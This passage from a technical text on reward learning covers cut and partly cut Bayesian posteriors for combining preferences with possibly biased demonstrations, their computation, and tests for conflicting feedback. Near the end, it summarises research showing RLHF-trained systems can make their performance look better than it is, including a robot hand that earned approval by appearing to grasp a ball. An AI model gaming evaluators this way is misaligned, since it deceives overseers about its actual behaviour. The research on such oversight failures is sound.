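This is the condition for squared error. The matrix M describes how much more the cut estimates vary than the full ones. Its trace, tr(M), is the total extra variance over all the parameters, and its norm, ‖M‖, is the extra variance in the direction where it is largest. When the condition holds, the cut's point estimates are *inadmissible*, meaning that another method can match or improve on them in every case. The theorem also guarantees that shrinkage is at least as good as the full posterior once the bias is large enough.

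A reward with only one unknown weight fails the condition, because the trace and the norm are then equal. Adding demonstrator parameters doesn't help, since all the cut's extra variance in φ comes from its uncertainty about w. If the extra variance is spread evenly over several weights, the theorem needs at least three of them, and the simple formula that puts all the saved variance in the numerator needs four. A reward with many weights can still fail the condition if the demonstrations improve the estimate of one weight far more than the others.

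The condition resembles one in a result by Charles Stein, who showed that shrinkage can improve on the obvious estimate of several unknown means only if there are at least three. It also fits the limit that Oberst and colleagues describe for estimates of a single number.

In the running example, the shrinkage estimate does lose to the cut at some levels of bias:

| Actual bias b | Full posterior | Shrinkage | Cut |
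|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

For the nervous driver, shrinkage has an expected squared error about 40 per cent higher than the cut's. A constant weight of 0.2 would have given an error of 0.035, but ω depends on the gap, which varies between data sets. When chance pulls the preference estimate towards the driver's biased one, the channels seem to agree, and ω rises when it should fall. Shrinkage still avoids the very large errors of the full posterior. It does worst with moderate biases, which are large enough to distort the estimate but small enough to be mistaken for chance.

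Frazier and Nott point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shrinkage can also help where the theorem gives no guarantee. But they warn that with any positive ω, the mixture loses the reliable intervals that the cut posterior gives for w. A developer who needs those intervals more than the best single estimate has a reason to use the cut posterior even when shrinkage has the lower risk.

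### Simulations

Frazier and Nott tested shrinkage in the simulation of an unknown mean described earlier, where they contaminated between 0 and 90 per cent of the suspect observations. The shrinkage estimate had a smaller squared error than the cut estimate at every level of contamination, although the two were almost equal at 90 per cent. Shrinkage did even better when they estimated five means at once.

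The largest contamination shifted the suspect average by only about 0.16, or 1.6 standard deviations of the clean estimate. The nervous driver's bias is 2.5 standard deviations of the preference estimate, so the simulation doesn't cover his case. In another version, Frazier and Nott scored the single mean together with the unknown variance of the suspect data, and shrinkage was slightly worse than the cut at the highest levels of contamination, where the median ω was still about 0.30.

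Their second simulation used the same model of 100 groups as the one by Nott and colleagues, in which the trusted module estimates the scatter within each group. They broke the suspect module's assumption about the group means by setting the mean of the first group to 50/J, where J was the number of observations per group, so larger groups came with a milder error. The table gives the posterior risk for the scatter in the first group, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 500 repetitions:

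| J | Mean of the first group | Shrinkage | Full posterior | Cut | Average ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.97 | 4.69 | 3.58 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

With J = 5, the full posterior is more than 800 times worse than the cut. It can fit the stray mean only with a very wide spread for the observations in that group. Shrinkage matches the cut in this case and beats both alternatives in the other four. The theorem does not guarantee these results, because Frazier and Nott based ω on only one parameter, and the dimension condition fails in that case.

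Carmona and Nicholls tested the power version on the biased-data example, using 25 clean observations with a standard deviation of 2 and 50 biased ones with a standard deviation of 1. The true bias was again 1, but its prior had a standard deviation of 0.5, making it less overconfident than Jacob and colleagues' prior. They generated 1,000 data sets and, for each one, chose the η that gave the best predictions.

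The best η was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36 per cent of the data sets. The semi-modular estimate of the unknown quantity was more accurate than the cut estimate in 46 per cent, equally accurate in 53.8 per cent and less accurate in 0.2 per cent. Learning the bias again in the second stage also gave a better estimate of it than the temporary copy. However, Carmona and Nicholls chose η using the process that generated the data, which a developer would not know. The figures therefore show how much a well-chosen η can improve the estimates, and a developer who has to estimate η should expect a smaller improvement.

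Both pairs of researchers also used the same archaeological data to study whether farmers in early Mesopotamia spread over more land, and cultivated it less intensively, as cities grew, but their methods gave different results. The two modules shared the unknown amounts of manure on ancient fields, which one inferred from nitrogen in cereal grains and the other, less trusted, predicted from settlement size. Carmona and Nicholls chose η = 0.82, which gave odds of 117 to 1 that farming became less intensive in larger settlements, compared with 5.5 to 1 under the cut. For the parameter that measures this trend, Frazier and Nott's formula gave ω = 0, a complete cut. For other parameters in the same model, it gave weights between 0.2 and 1. Carmona and Nicholls wanted good predictions, while Frazier and Nott wanted an accurate estimate of one parameter at a time. Nobody knows the true answer,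 so we can't tell from these data which choice was better.

### Learning the influence parameter

A developer cannot just give η a prior and learn it along with w. A likelihood raised to a power no longer sums to one over all possible data, so Bayes' theorem does not apply to η in the usual way. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* instead proposes computing the semi-modular posterior for each candidate η from training data, then using held-out data to work out how plausible each η is.

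The method has two versions. The version for prediction scores the held-out observations one at a time, so evidence about η builds up and the estimate normally narrows to a single value. The version for estimating parameters scores all the held-out observations together, which in large samples amounts to measuring how much probability the posterior gives to the best-fitting parameter value. This provides only one piece of evidence, so η remains uncertain no matter how much data the developer holds out.

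In the running example, suppose the family answers so many extra questions that the developer knows w is exactly 1.0. If all values of η were equally plausible beforehand, there is now a 50 per cent chance that η is below 0.11 and a 95 per cent chance that it is below about 0.37. The full posterior is practically ruled out, but the best power, 0.04, is not much more plausible than the cut or a power of 0.1. More answers from the family can't reduce this uncertainty about η, because the developer has seen only one driver with one bias.

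The method can also learn η together with a second setting that limits the influence of outliers. It often selects η = 0, which is the cut. In simulations, the resulting posteriors outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference on test data, and in a large text-analysis problem the method chose the best or nearly the best settings.

### Several influence parameters at once

A developer cannot use cuts to rank several suspect channels, as the earlier example with corrections showed. With a separate influence parameter for each channel, the developer can let the corrections count for more than the demonstrations.

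Kock and colleagues developed this idea for *copula* models, which describe the distribution of each variable separately and then join them with a function for their dependence. They trust the dependence function but suspect the separate distributions, so they give each distribution its own influence parameter between 0 and 1. If each of d suspect modules could only be cut or kept, there would be 2^d combinations to compare. The continuous parameters let them search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the settings tried so far to pick the next one.

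In a simulation with 100 data sets of 1,000 observations, the model had two variables and used the wrong kind of distribution for the second. Partial influence for both gave a better overall fit than the full posterior or any combination of cuts. Cutting only the faulty module improved the estimates of the second variable and of the dependence between the two, but worsened the estimate of the first variable, which was modelled correctly. So even a developer who knows which module is wrong can't assume that cutting only that module will improve every estimate. In an application to financial data, the search gave an influence of 1.00 for stock market volatility, 0.61 for the yields of the safest corporate bonds and 0.00 for the yields of riskier ones. Both bond distributions fitted the data poorly, and the fit was worse for the riskier bonds.

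None of these studies used human feedback, and reward channels can have a problem that separate influence parameters don't address. In the running example, the corrections centre on 1.1 with a precision of 50. If the developer knew the size of each bias, the formula for the best power would give 0.67 for the corrections and 0.04 for the demonstrations. The weights would then be 40 per cent for the preferences, 54 per cent for the corrections and 6 per cent for the demonstrations, with an expected squared error of 0.019. Using the corrections at full power and cutting the demonstrations would reduce the error slightly, to 0.018.

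The powers do worse here because the formula treats each bias separately, but both channels err in the same direction, so their errors add up. This is likely whenever one nervous person provides both kinds of feedback. A bias term shared by both models can represent the common cause, and it prevents the system from counting the channels' agreement as independent confirmation.

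## Computing cut and partly cut reward posteriors

In the kitchen door example, computing the cut posterior took only a few sums because the system considered two values of w and two of β_D. A reward with many weights has too many possible values to list, so the system draws samples from the posterior instead. The usual method is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which moves from value to value in small random steps and spends more time where the posterior is high.

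For w alone, the system only has to sample p(w | P). Estimating the demonstrator parameters φ as well is harder.

### A constant that does not cancel

A typical MCMC step proposes a new value and compares its probability with that of the current one. Only the ratio matters, so the sampler never has to calculate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written out in full, however, the cut posterior is

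p_cut(w, φ | P, D) ∝ p(w) × p(P | w) × p(φ) × p(D | w, φ) / p(D | w)

The feedback term p(D | w) in the denominator changes with w. For a step from w = 1 to w = 5 at the kitchen door, the ratio contains the factor 1,457/96, or about 15. With several continuous demonstrator parameters, the feedback term becomes an integral that the sampler would have to evaluate for every w it proposes. Plummer notes that this integral has an exact formula only in very simple models.

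### Why the obvious shortcut fails

WinBUGS and its successor OpenBUGS use Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of unknowns at a time given the current values of the others. With the cut function in these programs, the sampler would update w from the preferences alone and φ from the demonstrations.

This works if the program can draw a fresh φ for each new w. Usually it can only move φ one step from its old value, which suited the previous w. An ordinary Gibbs sampler keeps the two matched because its update of w depends on the current φ. With the cut function, φ lags behind w, and the size of the lag depends on the kind of step.

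The running example shows the effect. With no prior opinion about the nervous driver's bias b, its mean for a given w is again 1.5 − w, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose each update keeps a fraction ρ of the distance between the old b and 1.5 − w, and adds just enough noise to give the right distribution if w never moved. When the sampler draws a new w before every update, the long-run variance of b is

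0.04 × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) + 0.01

| Fraction ρ kept at each update | Standard deviation of b | 95% interval for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fresh draw) | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 |

Only the top row shows the cut posterior. The bottom row is almost as narrow as the two-step method's interval of 0.30 to 0.70. Running the sampler longer does not help, because each version has already converged to a different distribution.

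Plummer found the same fault in the HPV study. He ran OpenBUGS with three update methods, using two chains for each. Each method's two chains agreed, so each method would have passed a standard convergence check. But the three methods gave different distributions for the slope, and the default method's distribution was not the closest to the right answer.

An extra acceptance step could correct the error, but calculating it requires p(D | w) again. Plummer's approximate remedy moves the shared parameter to its new value in many small steps and updates the other parameters after each one. In the HPV study, the result had nearly settled by 64 to 128 steps. He calls the justification heuristic, and the user has to check separately that there are enough steps.

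### Two stages for a reward

A sounder approach finishes with w before it starts on φ. Carmona and Nicholls use such a method, nested MCMC, for semi-modular posteriors. For a cut reward posterior, it works as follows:

1. Run a sampler on p(w) × p(P | w). Discard the early steps and keep N₁ well-spaced values of w. This stage needs only the returns of the trajectories that the family compared.
2. For each of these values, solve the planning problem to find the action values Q_w at the states in the demonstrations.
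3. Holding w fixed, run a new chain of N₂ steps on p(φ) × p(D | w, φ), and keep only the last φ.
4. Collect the N₁ pairs of w and φ.

Within each chain in step 3, w is fixed, so the feedback term cancels. In the running example with ρ = 0.9, an inner chain of 44 steps reduces the kept fraction to 1 per cent and brings the standard deviation of b back to 0.22. The method is exact only in the limit of large N₁ and N₂. Inner chains that are too short leave an error that sampling more values of w cannot remove.

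Carmona and Nicholls estimate that the inner chains take up to N₂ times as much computation as an ordinary MCMC run. For rewards, however, the cut posterior can be faster to sample than the full posterior, because a standard sampler for the full posterior needs a new plan for every w it proposes. If a plan takes an hour, 100,000 steps in sequence take more than 11 years. Stage one of the cut needs no plans, and stage two needs 1,000 if the developer keeps 1,000 values of w from stage one. These plans are independent of each other, so 100 machines can finish them in ten hours.

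Fewer plans may be enough. In the HPV study, Plummer compared 1,000 draws of the infected shares with 20 draws and a normal approximation. The 20 draws gave about the right centre and spread for the slope, but were less accurate in the tails.

The amount of computation in stage two also depends on what φ contains. The rationality parameter β_D only multiplies the action values, so the whole inner chain can reuse one plan per w. If β_D is the only unknown, the system can skip the chain, calculate the likelihood on a fine grid of β_D values and draw from the result. A demonstrator's discount rate or mistaken beliefs about a slippery floor change the action values themselves, so every step of the inner chain needs its own plan. With N₂ = 100, the 1,000 plans become 100,000.

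Using the demonstrations even partially brings planning back into stage one, because for any η above 0 the sampler has to score them for every w it proposes. Setting η = 0.04 therefore requires as much planning as the full posterior. Each value of η needs its own run, although the runs can go in parallel. A mixture of the full and cut posteriors needs only one run for each posterior, whatever the pooling weight ω.

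### Alternatives to the inner chain

Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, remove the error that a short chain leaves. They run two chains with the same update rule and linked random numbers, so that the chains eventually meet and then stay together. They use the differences between the chains before they meet to correct each run's estimate, so that the average over many short runs is right. *Stochastic Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models* (2020) compares this method with others on a cut posterior. The coupled chains did best on every measure when the suspect module had one parameter. With 20 parameters, they took considerably longer than the paper's own algorithm to reach similar accuracy, because chains take longer to meet in many dimensions. The method should therefore suit a driver model with a β_D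 and one or two biases.

*Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) replaces the chains with repeated optimisation. When the method is applied to rewards, each repetition gives every answer from the family a random weight, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and finds the w that best fits the weighted answers and the prior. It then gives the demonstrations random weights and finds the best φ for that w. The spread of results over many repetitions represents the uncertainty. If φ contains only β_D or a bias term, each repetition needs one plan, and the repetitions can all run in parallel.

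The bootstrap centres on the same values as the cut posterior, but its spread can differ, which is an advantage when the model's variance is wrong. In one simulation, the suspect data had twice the variance specified in the model and were correlated with the trusted data. Over 1,000 data sets, the 95 per cent intervals for the sum of the two parameters contained the target value 84 per cent of the time with the cut posterior and 94 per cent with the bootstrap. The target was the limit of two-step estimation as the data grow, which may differ from the truth if the model is wrong.

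The theory assumes independent observations, so each weight should apply to a whole demonstration, not a single step. Even then, the bootstrap cannot detect a habit that all the demonstrations share. It also relies on large samples. If the family has answered only a few questions and has always chosen the slower trip, the best-fitting w has no upper limit without a prior.

A normal approximation needs even less computation. Pompe and colleagues centre it on the two-step estimates and prove that, under suitable conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the running example it is exact, with a variance for b of 1/100 + 1/25 = 0.05. But the slope of the action values changes wherever the best route changes, and an approximation based on one value of w misses any such change elsewhere. Frazier and Nott instead use a separate normal approximation for φ at each w, so its width can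 change with w. They used these approximations to build a semi-modular posterior that is quick to compute and gives results similar to Carmona and Nicholls's version.

### Variational cuts

*Variational inference* searches a manageable family of distributions for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (Yu, Nott and Smith, 2021) applies it to cuts in two steps. For rewards, the first step would fit a distribution q(w) to the preferences. The second would freeze q(w), so that the demonstrations cannot change it, and fit q(φ | w) by bringing the joint distribution as close as possible to the full posterior. The full posterior has no feedback term in its denominator, so the system never has to calculate one. Yu and colleagues report that their method is about ten times as fast as existing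 MCMC methods.

Many variational methods use a family of distributions in which all the unknowns are independent, which is called a mean-field approximation. Yu and colleagues show that this understates the uncertainty about the suspect module's parameters. For the nervous driver, it would give b a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.22, the same error the two-step method makes.

Carmona and Nicholls (2022), in *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors*, extend the approach to partial cuts and identify a trap. The natural objective is to minimise the divergence from the semi-modular posterior, which splits into two parts:

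KL(q(w, φ̃) ‖ p_η(w, φ̃ | P, D)) + average over q(w) of KL(q(φ | w) ‖ p(φ | w, D))

In the first part, η controls how much the demonstrations affect w. The second part measures how well q(φ | w) approximates the right distribution. If the approximation is better for some values of w than for others, the optimiser can lower the total by moving q(w) towards those values. The demonstrations then influence the reward even at η = 0.

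Their solution is a *stop-gradient*. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter to reduce the loss. A stop-gradient lets a calculation use a number but treats it as a constant when computing those adjustments. Carmona and Nicholls apply it to the shared parameter in the part of the loss that fits φ, and they give q(w), q(φ | w) and q(φ̃ | w) separate parameters. A single training run then reaches the same solution as fitting the distributions in two stages. At η = 0, the family must also be able to match the prior of the temporary copy φ̃ exactly, or that prior can distort w.

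They also train one network that takes η as input and produces the approximate posterior for any value of η. This makes it practical to compare many combinations of influence parameters, and one of their examples has 30 possible cuts.

Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, need neither the trusted data nor the trusted model, only a set of draws from its posterior. They train a *normalising flow*, a neural network that turns simple random noise into samples from a complicated distribution. In reward learning, the flow would take a draw of w and produce values of φ. Its objective is

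average over the draws w_i of KL(q(φ | w_i) ‖ p(φ | w_i, D))

Training never changes the draws, so the demonstrations cannot affect w. The system could therefore solve one planning problem per draw and reuse the action values throughout training, as long as those values don't depend on φ. The family could also keep its answers private and share only the draws.

### Blocking the gradient in a neural reward model

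Many neural reward models learn from all their channels at once by minimising a sum of losses. If such a model calculates the demonstration loss directly from the rewards, a stop-gradient on the rewards in that loss creates a cut. The preference loss still trains the reward network, and the demonstration loss trains only the demonstrator parameters.

The running example has a small version of this, with the overconfident prior that gives b a standard deviation of 0.1:

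loss = ½ × 25 (w − 1.0)² + ½ × 100 (w + b − 1.5)² + ½ × 100 b²

Suppose training has reached w = 1.0 and b = 0.25. The preference term is then at its minimum, but the slope of the demonstration term with respect to w is 100 × (1.0 + 0.25 − 1.5) = −25, so gradient descent raises w. Ordinary training ends at w = 1.33 and b = 0.08, the means of the full posterior. If the demonstration term's gradient with respect to w is blocked, training stays at w = 1.0 and b = 0.25, the means of the cut posterior.

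### How demonstrations could still leak through MAVRL

MAVRL needs a different block because its demonstration loss doesn't use the reward network. What follows is inferred from the algorithm Baur and colleagues published and has not been tested.

MAVRL trains two networks. The reward network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, and preferences and ratings train it through returns. The *action-value network* estimates Q, and demonstrations and stops (a person halting the robot) train it directly. This avoids repeated planning, which cut the time on small grids from about 155 seconds with MCMC to about 5. A consistency term links the networks by rewarding agreement with

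reward(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action taken there. MAVRL calculates this term on transitions from all the feedback, including the demonstrations.

A stop-gradient on the rewards in the demonstration loss would therefore change nothing. When the impatient driver turns towards the shelf, the demonstration loss raises Q for that turn. The consistency term then raises the estimated rewards on his route past the shelf, so the robot underestimates how much near misses matter.

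Leaving the demonstrated transitions out of the consistency term would not be enough either. The trips that the family compared also pass the kitchen door, where Q comes from the same action-value network. The demonstrations have already changed those Q values, so they would still influence the reward network through the compared trips.

A developer can close both routes by blocking the gradient from the consistency term to the reward network. But stops also affect the reward network only through that term, so blocking the gradient would cut their influence too. A developer who trusts the stops needs a second action-value network that learns from stops but never from demonstrations. The second network's consistency term can then train the reward network, using only transitions from trusted channels.

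Demonstrations could still affect the reward in two smaller ways. MAVRL pulls the reward towards its prior at every transition in a training batch, so the places the driver visited affect the reward even if his choices there do not. Baur and colleagues also limit the size of each gradient. If one limit covers both networks, a large demonstration gradient shrinks the reward network's step and can change the result of a finite training run. Leaving demonstrations out of the prior term and using a separate optimiser for each network would prevent both effects.

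Blocking also gives a poor estimate of the demonstrator parameters φ. The demonstrations still train the action-value network, which can learn to favour the shelf even though the protected reward favours the hall. The driver's impatience is then encoded in Q instead of φ. To estimate φ, the system has to calculate Q from the protected reward alone and hold it fixed. MAVRL's consistency term is not enough for this, because a′ is the action someone took rather than the best one.

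The simplest way to avoid all these leaks is to train the reward network on the trusted channels first, freeze it, and then use the demonstrations. A developer who prefers a single training run can test for leaks by training again with random trips in place of the demonstrations, keeping the same starting weights and sequence of preference batches. If the cut is complete, both runs should produce the same reward network.

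## Deciding whether to cut, and which channel to trust

A developer can compute the full posterior, the cut posterior or something in between, but the best choice depends on the demonstrator's bias, which nobody observes directly. The data contain one clue to this bias, the gap between the two channels' estimates of w.

### How often a test detects the bias

In the running example, the average gap over many data sets equals the bias b, and its standard deviation is √(1/P + 1/D) = 0.22. A standard 5 per cent test reports a conflict when the gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which happens with an unbiased driver in one data set out of twenty. The break-even bias, above which a cut improves the estimate, is exactly one standard deviation of the gap. At that bias, the standardised gap has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If Z is a standard normal variable, then

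Pr(detection) = Pr(Z > 1.96 − 1) + Pr(Z < −1.96 − 1) = 0.169 + 0.002 = 0.17

The result does not depend on P or D. More data makes a given driver's bias easier to detect, but it also lowers the break-even bias, and the test still misses a bias of the new break-even size five times out of six. A developer who knows which way the driver errs can use a one-sided test, which detects a bias of this size 26 per cent of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other 5 per cent test of the gap does better, so no test can settle whether to cut when the bias is near break-even.

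The next table shows what happens if a developer cuts the demonstrations when the two-sided test indicates a conflict and otherwise keeps them. The last three columns give the expected squared error.

| Bias b | Test reports a conflict | Full posterior | Test, then choose | Always cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| 0.22 | 17% | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.168 | 0.087 | 0.040 |
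| 2 | Almost always | 2.57 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

At the break-even bias, testing first is worse than either fixed choice. A large gap often means chance has pushed the preference estimate away from the true value, so the developer tends to rely on preferences alone in the data sets where they are least accurate.

The gap is more useful when combined with what the developer already knows about drivers. Suppose drivers are either unbiased or biased by 0.5. Before seeing the gap, the developer should cut if the chance of a biased driver is above 20 per cent, because the expected squared bias then exceeds 1/P + 1/D. A gap of 0.5 is about 12 times as likely with a biased driver as with an unbiased one, so after seeing a gap that large, the developer should cut if the initial chance was above about 8 per cent.

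### Do the demonstrations improve predictions?

Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between posteriors by how well they predict data. For the reward parameters, the developer compares two scores:

without demonstrations: log p(P)

with demonstrations: log p(P | D) = log ∫ p(P | w) p(w | D) dw

The developer keeps the distribution of w with the higher score, then chooses the distribution of φ that best predicts the demonstrations. The order matters because the preferences give w its intended meaning. In the demonstration model, w may instead describe what drives this driver's choices, and Jacob and colleagues warn that equating the two meanings is an extra assumption.

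The result can depend heavily on the prior. If the prior for w in the running example is normal with mean 0, the scores, up to a shared constant, are:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.78 |
| 10 | −3.23 | −1.92 |

With the same data, the developer correctly leaves out the nervous driver under the narrow prior but includes him under the wide one. The first score measures how well the prior predicts the family's answers, including the earliest ones. A wide prior predicts the earliest answers badly, so almost any demonstration improves the predictions.

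A developer can avoid this problem by checking whether the demonstrations still help once the family has answered some questions. Predicting the second half of the answers from the first half scores 0.00 without the demonstrations and −0.82 with them, even with a flat prior. Jacob and colleagues did something similar, for a technical reason, in an example with 30 groups of observations, scoring each group from its third observation onwards. The cut posterior predicted one group much better than the joint posterior did and the others about equally well, which revealed where the model failed. Scoring each driver or each kind of question separately could also show where a model of rewards fails.

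The scores favoured a modular approach in all four of Jacob and colleagues' examples. In one, they simulated 1,000 people whose treatment had no effect. The full posterior estimated a negative effect, and it was worse than the first module alone at predicting who received the treatment, scoring −664 against −633. But all four examples came from papers that had already argued for modular methods, so they provide little evidence about how often the scores would reject good data.

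Better prediction also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of w. Jacob and colleagues show that when a model is wrong, its prior can predict new data better than its posterior, because averaging over many parameter values can mimic noise the model omits. If the family answers less reliably than β_P implies, a wide distribution for w may predict well for the same reason.

### Scoring a partial weight

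Carmona and Nicholls choose the influence parameter η with a similar criterion, the *expected log pointwise predictive density*:

elpd(η) = average over new data (P′, D′) of log p_η(P′, D′ | P, D)

Here p_η is the semi-modular posterior's predictive distribution. The true process that generates new data is unknown, so they estimate the average by predicting each observation from the others, or by using WAIC, an approximation that takes less computation. They compute this estimate for a grid of η values and choose the η that scores best. They suggest reading the chosen η as a measure of fit, where 1 means no evidence of a problem and 0 means that the suspect module should have no influence on the shared parameters.

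Whether to cut depends on which data the developer wants to predict. In the HPV study, a cut was best for predicting the survey data, and the full posterior was best for predicting the cancer cases. The same conflict can arise with rewards. The full posterior predicted the impatient driver's next turn better than the cut did, although it was wrong about what the family wanted. If demonstrations outnumber answers, a score that includes both will mostly measure how well each posterior predicts the driver. A developer who wants to learn the family's values should score only predictions of the family's answers.

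Families give few answers, so these scores are noisy. Suppose each answer is a normal reading of w with a precision of 6.25, so that four answers give the precision of 25 in the running example. The expected score for a new answer is −0.51 under the cut, −0.52 with η = 0.04 and −0.98 under the full posterior. The cut's expected advantage over the full posterior reaches twice its standard error after about 17 new answers, but distinguishing the cut from η = 0.04 takes about 900. The choice matters less once there are 17 more answers, because the preferences alone then have a precision of 131, more than the original full posterior.

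Held-out preferences also test only the kinds of comparison the robot has already asked about. If the family has compared only equally loud trips, a driver who is badly wrong about noise gets the same score as one who is right, no matter how many of these answers are held out. To detect the error, the developer has to ask new questions about noise, or hold out a whole category of questions instead of a random selection.

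### Conflict checks

Chakraborty, Nott and colleagues (2022), in *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference*, measure how far the suspect data move the posterior. For rewards, the measure is

G(D) = KL(p(w | P, D) ‖ p(w | P))

They then ask whether this movement is unusually large. The developer draws w from the preference posterior and φ from its prior, simulates a set of demonstrations D′, and calculates G(D′). After many repetitions, the developer finds the tail probability

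Pr(G(D′) ≥ G(D))

A small value means that the real demonstrations moved the posterior further than expected under the model. In the running example, G is 2.4 for the nervous driver. In simulations it averages 0.8, and only 2.5 per cent of simulated sets reach 2.4.

With one weight and normal likelihoods, this check is equivalent to testing the gap, so it also detects a break-even bias only 17 per cent of the time. With many weights, it is more convenient than separate tests because it measures how far the whole posterior moves. It also tests everything the developer assumed about the demonstrator. Adding a bias term with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the model raises the tail probability for the same data to 36 per cent, and the conflict disappears.

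Chakraborty and colleagues also use the check to choose the pooling weight ω. They take the largest ω for which the mixture of the full and cut posteriors stays below the level of conflict, usually with a cutoff of 5 per cent. For the nervous driver this gives an ω of about 0.90, whereas the shrinkage formula gave 0.2. The posterior mean at 0.90 is 1.36. Their ω is much larger because the rule is meant to use as much of the full posterior as possible without a clear conflict, and a tail probability of 2.5 per cent is only just below the cutoff. A developer who wants a small error should not use this rule.

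Each simulated set of demonstrations needs its own posterior, which would be slow to compute for rewards that require planning. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid repeated fitting by simulating parameters and data together and fitting one mixture of normal distributions to the results. They can then read off an approximate posterior for any data set. They applied this method to a model of spreading cells, using 100,000 simulations. The part that describes how cells interact fitted real data badly, but the full and cut posteriors for the rate of cell division were similar. A known fault in one module therefore doesn't always require a cut, because it may not affect the parameter of interest.

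### Disagreement does not identify the faulty channel

So far, we have judged the demonstrations against the preferences. But the gap would also be 0.5, and every calculation of G would give the same result, if the family's true w were 1.5 and their answers were biased by the same amount in the other direction. We would then be cutting the wrong channel, which would raise the expected squared error 16-fold, from 0.018 with the full posterior to 0.29.

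The developer also can't tell from the size of the gap which channel is biased. If the developer initially considered a driving bias of 0.5 three times as likely as an answering bias of −0.5, it is still three times as likely after a gap of 0.5, because both explain the gap equally well. A third channel can help identify the biased one, but only if its errors have different causes, which rules out corrections from the same nervous driver.

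### When the preference model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model in earlier sections assumes that people compare the total reward in two trajectories. In 2023, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how close each trajectory comes to the best possible behaviour. If V(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s onwards, then in an environment without chance

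regret = V(start) − (return of the clip + V(end))

People are more likely to prefer the clip with less regret. The two models agree for complete trips with the same start, as in the table of three trips. They can disagree on short clips, which are common in practice.

Suppose one clip shows the robot already beside the shelf, where it can't avoid a near miss. It drives as well as it can and has one near miss in five seconds. Another clip shows five seconds of good driving in the hall. Both clips have zero regret, so someone who judges by regret chooses each half the time. Under the summed-reward model, the returns are −5 − w and −5, so an even split implies that w = 0. The robot would conclude that near misses don't matter, even if the family minds them a lot.

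Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers. They knew the true reward function because they had taught it to the workers, as amounts of money in a delivery game. The regret model predicted new answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model (roughly a 57 per cent probability on the actual answer), 0.62 for the summed-reward model (54 per cent) and 0.69 for guessing (50 per cent).

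Switching to the regret model means calculating V for every candidate reward, so preferences lose their computational advantage over demonstrations. The model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. But someone who doesn't know that the floor is slippery can make the same mistake when driving and when judging clips, and both channels will then give the same wrong answer. Comparing complete trips from the same starting point removes the need to choose between the two models, but it doesn't correct the mistake about the floor.

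People can also be wrong about what they saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people whose judgements train the system see only part of what happened. It proves that, under certain conditions, the trained system will make its performance look better than it is, go too far to make a good impression, or both.

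Suppose the family watches the robot through a camera that doesn't show the shelf. They can't see the near misses, so they compare trips by time alone and, if β_P = 0.5, choose the fast shelf trip over the hall 95 per cent of the time. The preference model reproduces this figure exactly with w = 0, so no check of its fit to the answers will reveal a problem. A driver standing in the room sees every near miss, so a cut would protect the wrong channel here.

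Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling what people believe happened. They describe a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and earned approval because the evaluators thought it was holding the ball. A system that knew about this mistaken belief could conclude that people like it when the hand grasps the ball. However, the developer has to know or approximate the belief, and some ambiguity about the reward can remain even then. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about everything they observe vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. The family's beliefs would not vary enough if the camera never showed a near miss. Lang and colleagues likewise find realistic cases where feedback leaves the reward ambiguous even though the system knows exactly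 what people could see.

### Several imperfect sources

Asking more people does not necessarily remove a shared or persistent bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse a system that receives preferences from M sources over K rounds. Each source may give answers with the wrong probabilities, but its total deviation from an ideal judge over all rounds is at most B. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which the system is still uncertain. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most

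√(K/M) + B

The first term comes from noise and shrinks with more sources, while the second comes from bias and doesn't shrink. There is also a proof that no algorithm can reduce the worst-case loss below the larger of the two terms. A standard algorithm that pools all the answers as if they were unbiased can lose as much as B√K, up to a maximum of K.

For example, with 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and a total deviation of 50, the bound for the algorithm is about 100, while simple pooling could lose about 5,000. Increasing the number of sources to 100 would lower the algorithm's bound only to 60.

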